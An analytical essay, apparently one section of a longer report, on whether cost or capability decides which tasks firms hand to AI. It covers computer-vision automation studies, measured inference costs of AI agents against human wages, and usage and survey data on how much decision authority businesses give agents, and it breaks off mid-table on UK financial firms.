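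The link from uncertainty to time is the weakest step. It rests mainly on psychology experiments in which people took longer to react, read or choose when they faced more uncertainty. A biologist who answers for the result might want to recheck the 252 species that the system ruled out, and then the system would save her much less time. The model leaves out this verification cost. The paper cites a field experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate.

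The researchers based each task's required accuracy on a survey of 3,778 people who said they knew the occupations. In the model, automation is worthwhile for single firms for 10.8% of exposed pay, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, and the savings come from a few very large employers.

That 10.8% looks like a sharp fall from the 23% of two years earlier, but the two figures measure different things.

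| | The 23% figure | The 10.8% figure |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm can buy | A system as accurate as a worker | A system of any accuracy |
| Accuracy the task requires | That of the worst worker an employer would keep | That of a typical worker |
| What counts as automated | All the pay for a task that is worth automating | Pay for the visual part of the task, times the share of labour saved |
| Engineering cost | $1.765 million, then $242,840 a year | $2.14 million, then $295,000 a year |

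The first change gives firms more options, which can't make them worse off, so on its own it should have made automation attractive for more tasks. The other three changes lower the figure. The system must now match typical workers, who make fewer mistakes than the worst acceptable ones. A system that saves 60% of the labour on a task is now counted as saving 60% of the pay rather than all of it. Adjusting for wage growth also raises the engineering cost by about a fifth.

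Sharing has an even larger effect here than in the earlier study. When all the firms in an industry group use the same system, the share worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%. Extending the system to the whole economy raises it only slightly more, to 99.6%.

These results fit poorly with the paper's main conclusion that partial automation is often the best long-run arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points. Partial automation is usually best only for a firm acting alone, which doesn't have enough work to justify the cost of the last few points of accuracy. Under the model, most of the remaining human share of visual work would disappear if shared services became common.

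Even then, computer vision could profitably replace only work that accounts for less than 4% of all American pay. Airport security screeners are the most affected, with 24% of their working time worth automating at the industry level. This is because most of their visual tasks involve fewer than ten categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on exposed tasks, but these involve more than 250 categories, and automation would save less than half of that time.

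### From profitable tasks to decisions

Neither study measures who makes the decisions. O\*NET lists diagnosing fractures from X-rays as a task and divides it into analysing the data and diagnosing the condition. Svanberg and colleagues counted only the analysis as exposed because they assumed a professional would still make the official diagnosis. A hospital could therefore automate everything they counted without giving the software any authority.

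When a task is only partly automated, it is just as unclear who makes the decisions. Suppose a system saves 90% of the labour in checking parts at a factory. It might narrow down the possible faults for every part and leave each final call to an inspector, or it might pass or reject nine parts in ten by itself and send the doubtful ones to the inspector. The wage savings could be identical, but only the second system has decision authority. Agarwal and colleagues later found, in work the 2026 paper also cites, that it is best to let the machine settle the cases it is confident about and give people the uncertain ones.

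The studies also can't separate the effect of cost from that of capability, because they count capability as a cost. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024), the co-author Neil Thompson predicted more automation of tasks that are less complex or need less accuracy. We would expect the same if capability decided which tasks were automated first.

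A second assumption, which matters more here, is that a cheap but mediocre system cannot take over. Svanberg and colleagues reason that an employer would dismiss a person who performed below the required standard, so a machine that bad could not replace anyone. The break-even rule suggests that it could where errors cost the employer little. Both studies account for the loss from mistakes only through the accuracy that survey respondents said the job needs.

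The results count against the narrow version of the claim. Small and large bakeries pay similar wages and would pay the same per hour of work to run the vision system, but in the 2024 model only the large bakery automates. This favours the middle version, which adds integration cost. However, the result is a calculation about profit, not a record of what bakeries did.

Actual adoption loosely fits the pattern. Svanberg and colleagues cite a survey by McElheran and others, which found that fewer than 6% of American firms used AI-related technologies but that those firms employed 18% of workers. Large firms also have more data and technical staff, so size alone may not explain their higher adoption.

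The 2024 study's check against history is weaker still. Svanberg and colleagues tested whether their measures could predict which occupations had a higher risk of unemployment between 2010 and 2020. Exposure to computer vision and the economic attractiveness of automating with it together explained 10.9% of the variation. The closest alternative, an earlier index of how automatable each job is, explained 10.7% with a single variable. Attractiveness was linked to unemployment after accounting for exposure, which counts slightly in favour of cost. But people lose jobs for many reasons, and unemployment records don't show whether a machine took over any of their decisions.

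### Whether general models have cut the fixed cost

Both studies assume that a firm has to customise a vision model for each task. Vision-language models, which accept images and plain-language instructions, could make much of that work unnecessary. For example, a bakery could photograph its flour and ask a general model whether the flour looks mouldy.

Svanberg and colleagues thought in 2024 that general models were unlikely to displace specialised ones entirely. One of their case studies was a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They argued that no outside developer would have enough pictures of every firm's parts. They also expected progress in general models to slow as training costs rose. Thompson told MIT IDE that the study's model would remain a useful guide for some years unless the course of AI progress changed dramatically.

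Early tests supported their caution. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compared a detector trained on labelled images with two general models, Gemini Flash 2.5 and GPT-4. On everyday objects, the trained detector was correct about 91% of the time and the general models about 70%. The detector found none of the products outside its training. The general models found slightly more than half of those products, and about 30% of rare equipment such as underwater inspection gear. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) found that general models scored below 2% on difficult medical images when given no examples.

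Al-Hamadani calculates that labelling images to train a detector pays off only after about 55 million uses, which would make the general model cheaper for almost everyone. That threshold is unreliable, because in the paper's own cost table the trained detector has a higher total cost at every volume up to 200 million images. The calculation also includes only $300 for engineering, so it leaves out nearly everything that made the bakery's system expensive.

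General models have improved much since then, though unevenly. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and similar systems on many kinds of visual work. They increasingly match specialised models at interpreting what an image means, but are weaker at precise measurement. In *MarrBench* (2026), a set of classic vision tasks scored out of 100, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65, averaging 72 on computer-generated images but only 41 on real ones. On a circuit board with two faults, Gemini marked both, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed a thin stray trace. A factory that needs to catch such faults can't yet assume that every leading model will find them.

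Some visual work has been much harder for general models than for people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting connected shapes. People solved 96% of them and the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 11%, although the test predates GPT-6. Specialised data is also scarce. *AD-Copilot* (2026) assembled more than 620,000 training samples for an industrial inspection assistant because general models' training data contains few factory images or precise defect labels.

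The stronger evidence of falling costs concerns customisation itself. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), an AI agent wrote the code to adapt a vision model to a new task. Given five to twenty examples, it took 9 to 28 minutes and cost $1.59 to $4.57 in model fees. By comparison, the 2024 study's bare-bones build cost $165,000. In the tests for *FlashRT* (2026), agents prepared whole applications that process video and other media in real time, for $75 to $167 each plus the cost of the GPUs the agents used while working.

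Those prices cover only part of what the IBM engineers did. They exclude installing cameras, connecting the software to a production line, obtaining the firm's images and fixing the system when the lighting changes. Still, the prices suggest that the engineering figures in both studies are out of date. The 2026 study took the same IBM bill, which it dates to early 2018, and raised it in line with engineers' pay, but didn't account for the possibility that AI now does part of the engineering.

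The bakery example shows how much further costs would have to fall. If agents built the ingredient checker for free but bare-bones maintenance still cost $122,840 a year, a firm would need about 43 bakers to break even. For a bakery with five bakers to break even, the whole service, including the camera and repairs, would have to cost less than $14,400 a year, about 2% of the engineering cost in the original study. At that price, firm size would no longer explain which bakeries automate the task, and the baker's main concern would be the consequences of the camera approving bad flour.

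## Measured running costs of AI agents against human wages

Running the bakery's camera would cost about $240 a year, too little to affect whether the bakery bought it. AI agents use much more computing. An agent reads files, runs programs, checks the results and tries again. At each step, the model rereads much of the earlier material. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Most of the cost comes from text the agents read rather than text they write.

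At that scale, inference cost might keep a model from being used for tasks it can do. The narrow version of the cost claim is true only if this happens, and happens more for some tasks than for others.

### Time horizons and cost ratios

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the stated rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

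The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task divided by what a person would be paid to do it. If an engineer paid $120 an hour would need two hours for a repair, the human cost is $240. An agent that makes the same repair for $12 of inference has a cost ratio of 5%.

An agent's bill can double from $12 to $24 because it takes on a longer repair or because it spends more on the same one. If the agent moves from a two-hour repair to a four-hour repair, its cost stays at 5% of what a person would be paid for the work. If it spends $24 on the two-hour repair, that share rises to 10%. Only a rising share brings the agent closer to costing as much as a person, and the bill alone doesn't show whether the share has risen.

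### Ord's case that peak performance is getting expensive

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that the ratio was probably rising. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its budget per task. The human line on the chart is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, until more spending barely increases the time horizon.

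Ord calculated an hourly cost from these curves. If a model with a budget of B dollars per task reaches a horizon of h(B) hours, its hourly cost is

B / h(B)

The cost per hour of task horizon is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where raising the budget by 1% lengthens the horizon by 1%. Past that point, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. He places the saturation point where raising the budget by 10% lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

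At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Near the models' limits, the hourly cost rose to $13 for Grok 4 and to $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. These rates imply budgets of about $10 and $240 per task, so GPT-5 needed roughly 25 times the money for tasks less than three times as long.

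Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical uses of agents would increasingly lag behind METR's headline results. He warned that his sample was small and that the chart's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

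If Ord is right, some abilities will exist for a while before anyone can afford to use them, and price could decide which ones firms use first. But a high hourly cost near a model's limit can reflect a lack of capability, because a model can keep running up costs after it has stopped making progress.

### What successful runs cost

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, it selected the completed tasks that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon, and estimated the price of each run from its token count. For recent frontier models, the median successful run cost about 3% of what a person would have cost.

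The ratio of running costs to human wages showed no upward trend as models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. The longer tasks that models completed weren't expensive relative to human pay either.

The reply also estimated how fast horizons would grow if firms limited spending to a set fraction of human pay. It defined an affordable horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within the limit. If a model completes 70% of tasks of some length, and 80% of those successes are within the limit, the combined chance is 56% and the length qualifies. With limits from a quarter to a thirty-second of human cost, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no limit. The tightest limit allows $7.50 for a two-hour task that a human would be paid $120 an hour to do.

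### Why the two methods disagree

Ord divides the budget needed for the longest tasks by a horizon that is shorter than those tasks. As an invented example, suppose a model completes one-hour tasks for $2 each and has a one-hour horizon with a $2 budget. Raising the budget to $16 lets it complete some four-hour tasks, but it still fails many of them, so the fitted horizon rises only to 1.6 hours. Ord's method then gives $16 divided by 1.6, or $10 an hour, even though the short tasks cost $2 an hour and the long ones $4 an hour.

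Similarly, GPT-5 completed tasks that take people one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10. Above about $10, its horizon grows mainly because it completes some tasks that take people four to sixteen hours. Across the models in the reply, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near the horizon.

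The reply's method is the better guide to what a firm would pay, because a firm that allows $16 per task doesn't spend $16 on every task. Ord's figures instead show how much a firm must be willing to spend on a single task to get the model's best performance.

The 3% figure has weaknesses too. METR's data gave only the total number of tokens, so the reply assumed equal numbers of input and output tokens, which have different prices. The reply checked this assumption against the few runs with exact costs and found it reasonable.

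Selection is a bigger problem, because the tasks an agent finishes may be the easier ones. If three of ten similar-looking four-hour repairs have an obvious fix, an agent that finishes those three for $5 each and fails at the other seven will seem very cheap, although nobody knows what the other seven would have cost to finish. Counting the money spent on failed runs doesn't show that cost. It did raise the median, but mainly for OpenAI's older reasoning models, so wasted spending doesn't explain the result.

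Even if the true ratio were several times higher, inference would still be much cheaper than labour on most tasks these models can complete. If inference is cheap for almost everything a model can do, its cost can't explain why firms hand over one decision years before another.

### The cost of a result that someone can use

Because some attempts fail, *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models with human experts by the expected cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. At 3% of the human price, an attempt at the two-hour repair costs $7.20. If half the attempts succeed, and failures cost as much as successes, each correct repair costs $14.40, or 6% of the human price.

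This assumes that someone can recognise a failure at no cost. METR can, because its tasks come with scoring methods, but most employers can't. If each check costs v and catches every failure, the expected cost of an accepted result becomes

(c + v) / p

where c is the inference cost of an attempt and p is the chance of success. The next table applies this to the two-hour repair, with an engineer checking every attempt at $120 an hour. The checking times are invented.

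| Time to check each attempt | Inference, per correct repair | Checking, per correct repair | Total as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14.40 | $0 | 6% |
| 20 minutes | $14.40 | $80 | 39% |
| 60 minutes | $14.40 | $240 | 106% |

If checking takes 20 minutes, free inference would save $14.40, while halving the checking time would save $40. If checking takes an hour, it would be cheaper for the engineer to make the repair, but cutting the check by about four minutes would be enough to make the agent cheaper.

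The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the model failed because the problem is beyond its ability, further attempts may fail for the same reason.

### When more attempts stop helping

METR (2026) examined this problem with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, so METR valued it at roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then ran agents starting from a March 2026 record of just under 86 seconds and compared their progress with what people would have achieved for the same money.

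METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people become better value for money than the agent. The measured horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no real speed-up, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved significantly on the contest's record. METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

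METR suggests that an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget won't do twice as well on $2,000, because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found the easy ones, more money doesn't help it much, although a person could still make progress. Past that point, the agent costs more than a person because its capability is limited, as with Ord's models near their limits.

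In most runs, 70–90% of the money went on the computing needed to test the agents' ideas rather than on inference. METR thinks its setup ran experiments inefficiently, but its results still show that an agent can have a large computing bill without the model being expensive to run.

### Cheap attempts at tasks that models fail

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) separates price from accuracy more clearly, because its tasks are small and every model is cheap to run. The paper tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and decoding letters, and each model attempted each task 20 times. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.5% correctly. Their 20 attempts at a task cost less than 25 cents on average, or under 1.25 cents per attempt.

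Belotti and colleagues assumed a payment of 25 cents per correct answer, which they consider low for online experiments. At that rate, every model would have made a profit. Average accuracy across the models was 100% for addition, but only 27% for counting the zeros in a grid and 25% for small Sudoku puzzles. Inference was cheap for every task, so capability determined which tasks the models could take over reliably. The experiment counted any answer longer than 2,048 tokens as wrong, which may have made the puzzles look harder for models than they are.

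Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview was 78% accurate and cost 3 cents for 20 attempts. At 25 cents per correct answer, someone secretly using it to do these tasks would earn about $3.87, compared with $3.92 using GPT-5.4, so they would have little reason to choose the more accurate model. A wrong answer loses them only the payment for that answer, and the experimenter does the checking. Under the break-even rule, the deployer's error cost is therefore very low, and a less capable system is almost as profitable.

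### Falling prices and rising frontier costs

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with model prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that gave the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 21 data points. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

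If an AI agent costs ten times a person's pay for the same task today, prices falling this fast would make the two equal in 12 to 17 months. But the price of running the newest frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold because developers reach higher scores with bigger models that reason for longer, while the previous year's scores become cheap to match.

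The rise supports part of Ord's argument. The tests have fixed questions, so longer tasks can't explain it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, about half the measured progress coincided with higher spending. But the link was much weaker for mathematics and software, and software is closer to what METR tests. A frontier model's cost can also rise several-fold and still be far below a person's pay.

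In some cases inference cost has made an ability too expensive to use in practice. Gundlach and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to have o3 solve the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI test. Few employers would pay that for a puzzle a person could solve. But such high prices tend to be temporary, because prices have fallen fastest for the highest performance. In the top band of GPQA-Diamond scores, the price of a given score fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

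### How much the bill varies

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can cost very different amounts. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the most expensive runs generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that costs varied more on expensive problems. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that identical runs can differ 30-fold in the number of tokens they use, which is presumably an extreme case. If an ordinary run costs 3% of a person's pay, a run that costs 30 times as much would still cost less than the person, at 90% of that pay.

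Clearer instructions make agents cheaper to run. In the same paper, replacing a full specification with a plain prose description of the problem raised token use by 29.7% but did not change how much the runs varied. That would add about $2 to a $7.20 attempt, the cost of one minute of the engineer's time. Token savings alone would therefore not justify having engineers write longer specifications.

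*How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap* (Dolezal, 2026) compares the costs of two agents that attempted the same 49 ordinary changes to an open-source project. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, cost an estimated $44.00, or about 90 cents per change. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27.29, or about 56 cents per change. The larger changes accounted for the whole gap. An engineer paid $120 an hour earns 90 cents in 27 seconds.

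Dolezal, whose company sells tools for coding agents, notes that these costs are per attempt. An accepted change costs more because the rejected attempts must be paid for too. Even if reviewers accepted only one attempt in ten, Claude Code's inference would cost about $9 per accepted change, probably far less than the reviewers' time.

### Teams that spend more on AI than on pay

Some teams nevertheless have AI bills larger than their payrolls. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". His team works on deep learning, so its bill may include training and experiments as well as agents. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him and a Stockholm software engineer who thinks he spends more than his salary on Claude. It also cites a report that Uber's engineers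 had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Fortune (2026) had put the median at just over $600 in mid-August. This roughly fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

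At $120 an hour, an engineer costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so the median AI bill of $2,400 is two and a half times as much. This comparison exaggerates how much more AI costs OpenAI than its researchers do, because the bill uses customer prices, which probably exceed OpenAI's own costs, and its researchers probably earn much more than $120 an hour.

The total bill can also be high when agents cost less per task than a person. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks a day at $240 each, and each task would take a person four hours and cost $480. The agents cost half as much as a person, but the daily bill is $2,400 because they do work that would take a person 40 hours.

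On average, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), a separate analysis of OpenAI usage, found that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. These figures measure activity, which may not have produced anything useful.

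Some evidence suggests that engineers produce more with AI. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. An employer that would never have paid people to do the extra work can't count the wages for it as a saving.

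OpenAI's agents also fail often. They completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates have risen sharply since March, perhaps partly because researchers choose more suitable tasks. A survey asked 101 people at the company how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to keep using frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If agents are worth 40% of a researcher, paying $2,400 a day for them makes sense only if a researcher costs at least $6,000 a day. OpenAI's lower internal costs would reduce that threshold.

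Heavy spending on AI doesn't always reflect careful judgement about its value. Landymore reports that Meta bases performance reviews partly on how much AI employees use, and that some engineers compete over their token bills. Those incentives could increase token use even where a person would do the work more cheaply.

A large bill also doesn't show that agents have decision authority. The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic had already incurred nearly all of the inference cost by then, so letting Claude deploy the fix would have added very little to the bill and saved the engineer some time. On running costs alone, Anthropic should have let it do so. Integration cost hardly explains why the decision was left to the engineer either, because Claude was already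 working on the pipeline. More plausible reasons are the damage a bad fix could do, the difficulty of confirming that the fix was safe, or a preference for human approval regardless of cost.

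## Usage records and company surveys: what firms hand over

Anthropic had an engineer approve Claude's repair, but other businesses may require human approval for different decisions. Usage records and company surveys can each cover many firms at once. AI companies can see what customers send to their models, though rarely who made the final decision. Regulators can ask firms what they let the software do, but must rely on them to answer accurately.

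### What businesses send to Claude

Appel and colleagues examined 1 million transcripts from August 2025 of businesses and developers using Claude through its API, which lets a customer's own software call the model. The customers in the sample accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic. Each transcript is one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. An AI classifier matched the transcripts to tasks in the O\*NET database and sorted them by how the person and the model divided the work.

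The researchers count a transcript as automation if the customer hands Claude a whole task and gives little or no feedback. They count it as augmentation if the customer is learning something, developing work with Claude or asking it to check a draft. In the API sample, 77% of transcripts showed automation and 12% augmentation. In Claude's consumer app, the split was nearly even.

Usage was concentrated in a few kinds of work. Tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs made up 44% of the API traffic, and office and administrative tasks about 10%. The least used 80% of task types accounted for 10.5%. Customers also used Claude to write marketing material (4.7%) and to process business and recruitment data (1.9%).

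### Whether cost plays an "immaterial role"

API customers pay by the token, so tasks that involve more text cost more. Appel and colleagues found that, across occupational groups, a 1% higher average cost was associated with about 3% more business use of Claude. Computer and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up much more of the traffic. The researchers concluded that cost plays an "immaterial role" in what businesses use Claude for, and that firms look for tasks where the model is strong and automation is worth much more than the API bill.

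Occupational groups differ in many ways besides cost, so Appel and colleagues also compared similar tasks, controlling for occupational group and for how people share each task with Claude in the consumer app. In this comparison, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use. At that rate, a task that costs twice as much gets about 18% less use, and one that costs ten times as much gets about half the use. Cost has the effect economists would expect, but the effect is small, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

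A basic limitation of the comparison is that a task's cost in this data mostly reflects its length. Suppose Claude answers a customer's email for 2 cents and repairs a program for $2. The email would have taken a $30-an-hour clerk two minutes, worth $1, and the repair would have taken a $120-an-hour engineer two hours, worth $240. Claude's cost is 2% of the clerk's for the email and under 1% of the engineer's for the repair. A business that cared only about saving money would therefore be keener to automate the repair, even though it costs a hundred times as much as the email.

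Later data suggests that this happens often. In the June 2026 edition of the same index, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations in its app to the occupations that usually do such work. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Tasks that cost more to run therefore tend to be those of better-paid workers, which could produce the positive link between cost and use even if businesses watched their costs closely.

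The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used only about a twentieth of the tokens. Relative to an hour's pay, the pharmacists' conversations cost less than a fiftieth as much. If the narrow version of the cost claim were right, pharmacists' tasks should have passed to AI much earlier than statistical assistants' tasks. Researchers could test this prediction if they knew how much working time each conversation replaced, but neither edition measures it.

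The sample also leaves out the tasks that would be most informative. If a high price kept businesses from using Claude for a task at all, that task would produce no transcripts. The comparison of similar tasks is even narrower, because it covers only those that appear in both the API and the consumer app. It can show how use varies among tasks people already give Claude, but not why they don't give it others. These omissions probably make cost look less important than it is.

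The calculation doesn't measure capability either. Appel and colleagues infer that capability matters because the API price explains so little. But the price of a token doesn't include connecting Claude to a firm's software, checking its answers or paying for its mistakes. Those costs could explain the pattern just as well. Programming, for example, suits the model, but programmers also keep their files in one place and can run tests that catch many errors. Appel and colleagues say that coding dominates partly because deployment is easy.

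Finally, all the customers in the sample had chosen Claude. *State of AI* (2026) suggests that such customers may care less about price than most. This study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, places one Claude model among the "premium leaders", for which businesses seem willing to pay more. Across all the models on the marketplace, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Nagle and Yue (2025) likewise found that closed models, which their developers keep private, accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens despite costing six times as much on average as open ones.

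Comparisons between models understate the effect of price if the expensive models are also better. Using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated a much stronger response in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Their preliminary figures suggest that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Some of that increase could come from customers switching models, which changes the company that gets the work but not whether AI does it.

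Together these studies are evidence against the narrow version of the claim. Businesses don't simply automate whatever uses the fewest tokens, which is unsurprising if running costs are a few per cent of wages. "Immaterial" fairly describes the API price at the levels businesses were already paying, but not the whole cost of delegation.

### The cost of giving the model enough information

The same data contains some evidence about integration. Appel and colleagues compared how much text customers supplied for each kind of task with how much Claude wrote in reply. They treated long replies as a rough sign of complex work. Customers pay for the text they supply, so they have a reason to include only what the model needs.

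Across tasks, 1% more input was associated with only 0.38% more output. If that relationship held within a single task, a customer who wanted a reply twice as long would have to supply about six times as much input. It may not hold, because the figure comes from comparing different tasks. The researchers also point out that some models perform worse on very long inputs.

Appel and colleagues give the example of a sales strategy for an important client. Claude would need the company's customer records and unwritten knowledge from account managers and outside contacts. A programmer's files, by contrast, are usually in a single repository. The researchers conclude that access to information may limit complex uses more than the model's ability does, and that some firms would have to reorganise and invest in new data systems to remove the limit.

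This supports the middle version of the cost claim if money can fix the problem, and the data explanation if it can't, for example because a client's contacts refuse to share what they know.

Other records are consistent with AI adoption having a large fixed cost. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, to the finances of American public companies. The companies that bought it were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and spent more intensively on research and on administration and sales. But larger companies also have other advantages, such as more money to experiment with, and the companies that didn't buy it may use another company's AI.

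Firms used ChatGPT Enterprise more after adopting it. The amount of text it produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Reorganisation takes money and time, which the price of a token doesn't include.

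### Automated work that people still control

The 77% figure is the share of exchanges classed as automation, not the share of decisions that businesses have handed to Claude. If the letting agency's program used Claude, Appel and colleagues would count its exchanges as automation both when it only wrote summaries and after it began refusing applicants. They note that API output often goes straight to customers or into other software, so some of these exchanges probably decide an outcome, but the transcripts don't show how many.

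Anthropic's separate study of agents looked at human control more directly. According to jc-aiwiki, a website with notes on the study, about 80% of the actions that agents took through the public API had some safeguard, 73% had a person involved and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Businesses can therefore delegate most of the work while keeping people in a position to stop it. However, the person involved may review the work only nominally, and a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, a customer whose bank account is wrongly frozen may miss the rent.

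Later editions of the index tried to measure autonomy itself. Appel and colleagues added a measure of it to the January 2026 edition. By June, Anthropic was rating Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the ordinary app and in Cowork, Anthropic's other agent product.

About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the app or Cowork but a single human instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code users more often choose the strongest model, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Claude Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Users gave the same model more latitude in one product than in another, which is a problem for the capability view. However,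 Claude Code may attract people who already like to delegate, which would support the willingness explanation instead.

The scale measures how much a task leaves to Claude's judgement, which is different from decision authority. Translation scores low because the original text largely determines the result, and building a website scores high because it involves many choices. A program that refuses every loan applicant below a fixed score would probably rate near the bottom, even though it decides who gets the money. Claude may have complete freedom in designing a website, but the site affects no one until its owner publishes it.

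Capability and trust are also hard to separate because they tend to rise together. According to jc-aiwiki, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have intervened less because Claude Code needed less help, because they had grown used to it, or both. PPC Land reports that, in the index's March 2026 edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months got successful results more often than newer users, even on the same kinds of task with the same model. Experience therefore seems to improve results as well as confidence in them.

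The time needed to check agents' work is a more visible limit on what firms hand over. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week, so employees built tools to monitor the agents. That fits the prediction that firms will rely on samples and automated tests as agents produce more than people can check, though Anthropic may not be typical because it makes the agents and adopted them unusually early.

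### What British financial firms let agents do

Financial regulators have asked about authority more directly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and that 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

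The headlines contrasted the 80% with the 2% that had given agents broad autonomy, but the categories in between are more informative. The shares overlap because a firm could report several kinds of agent. The firm counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
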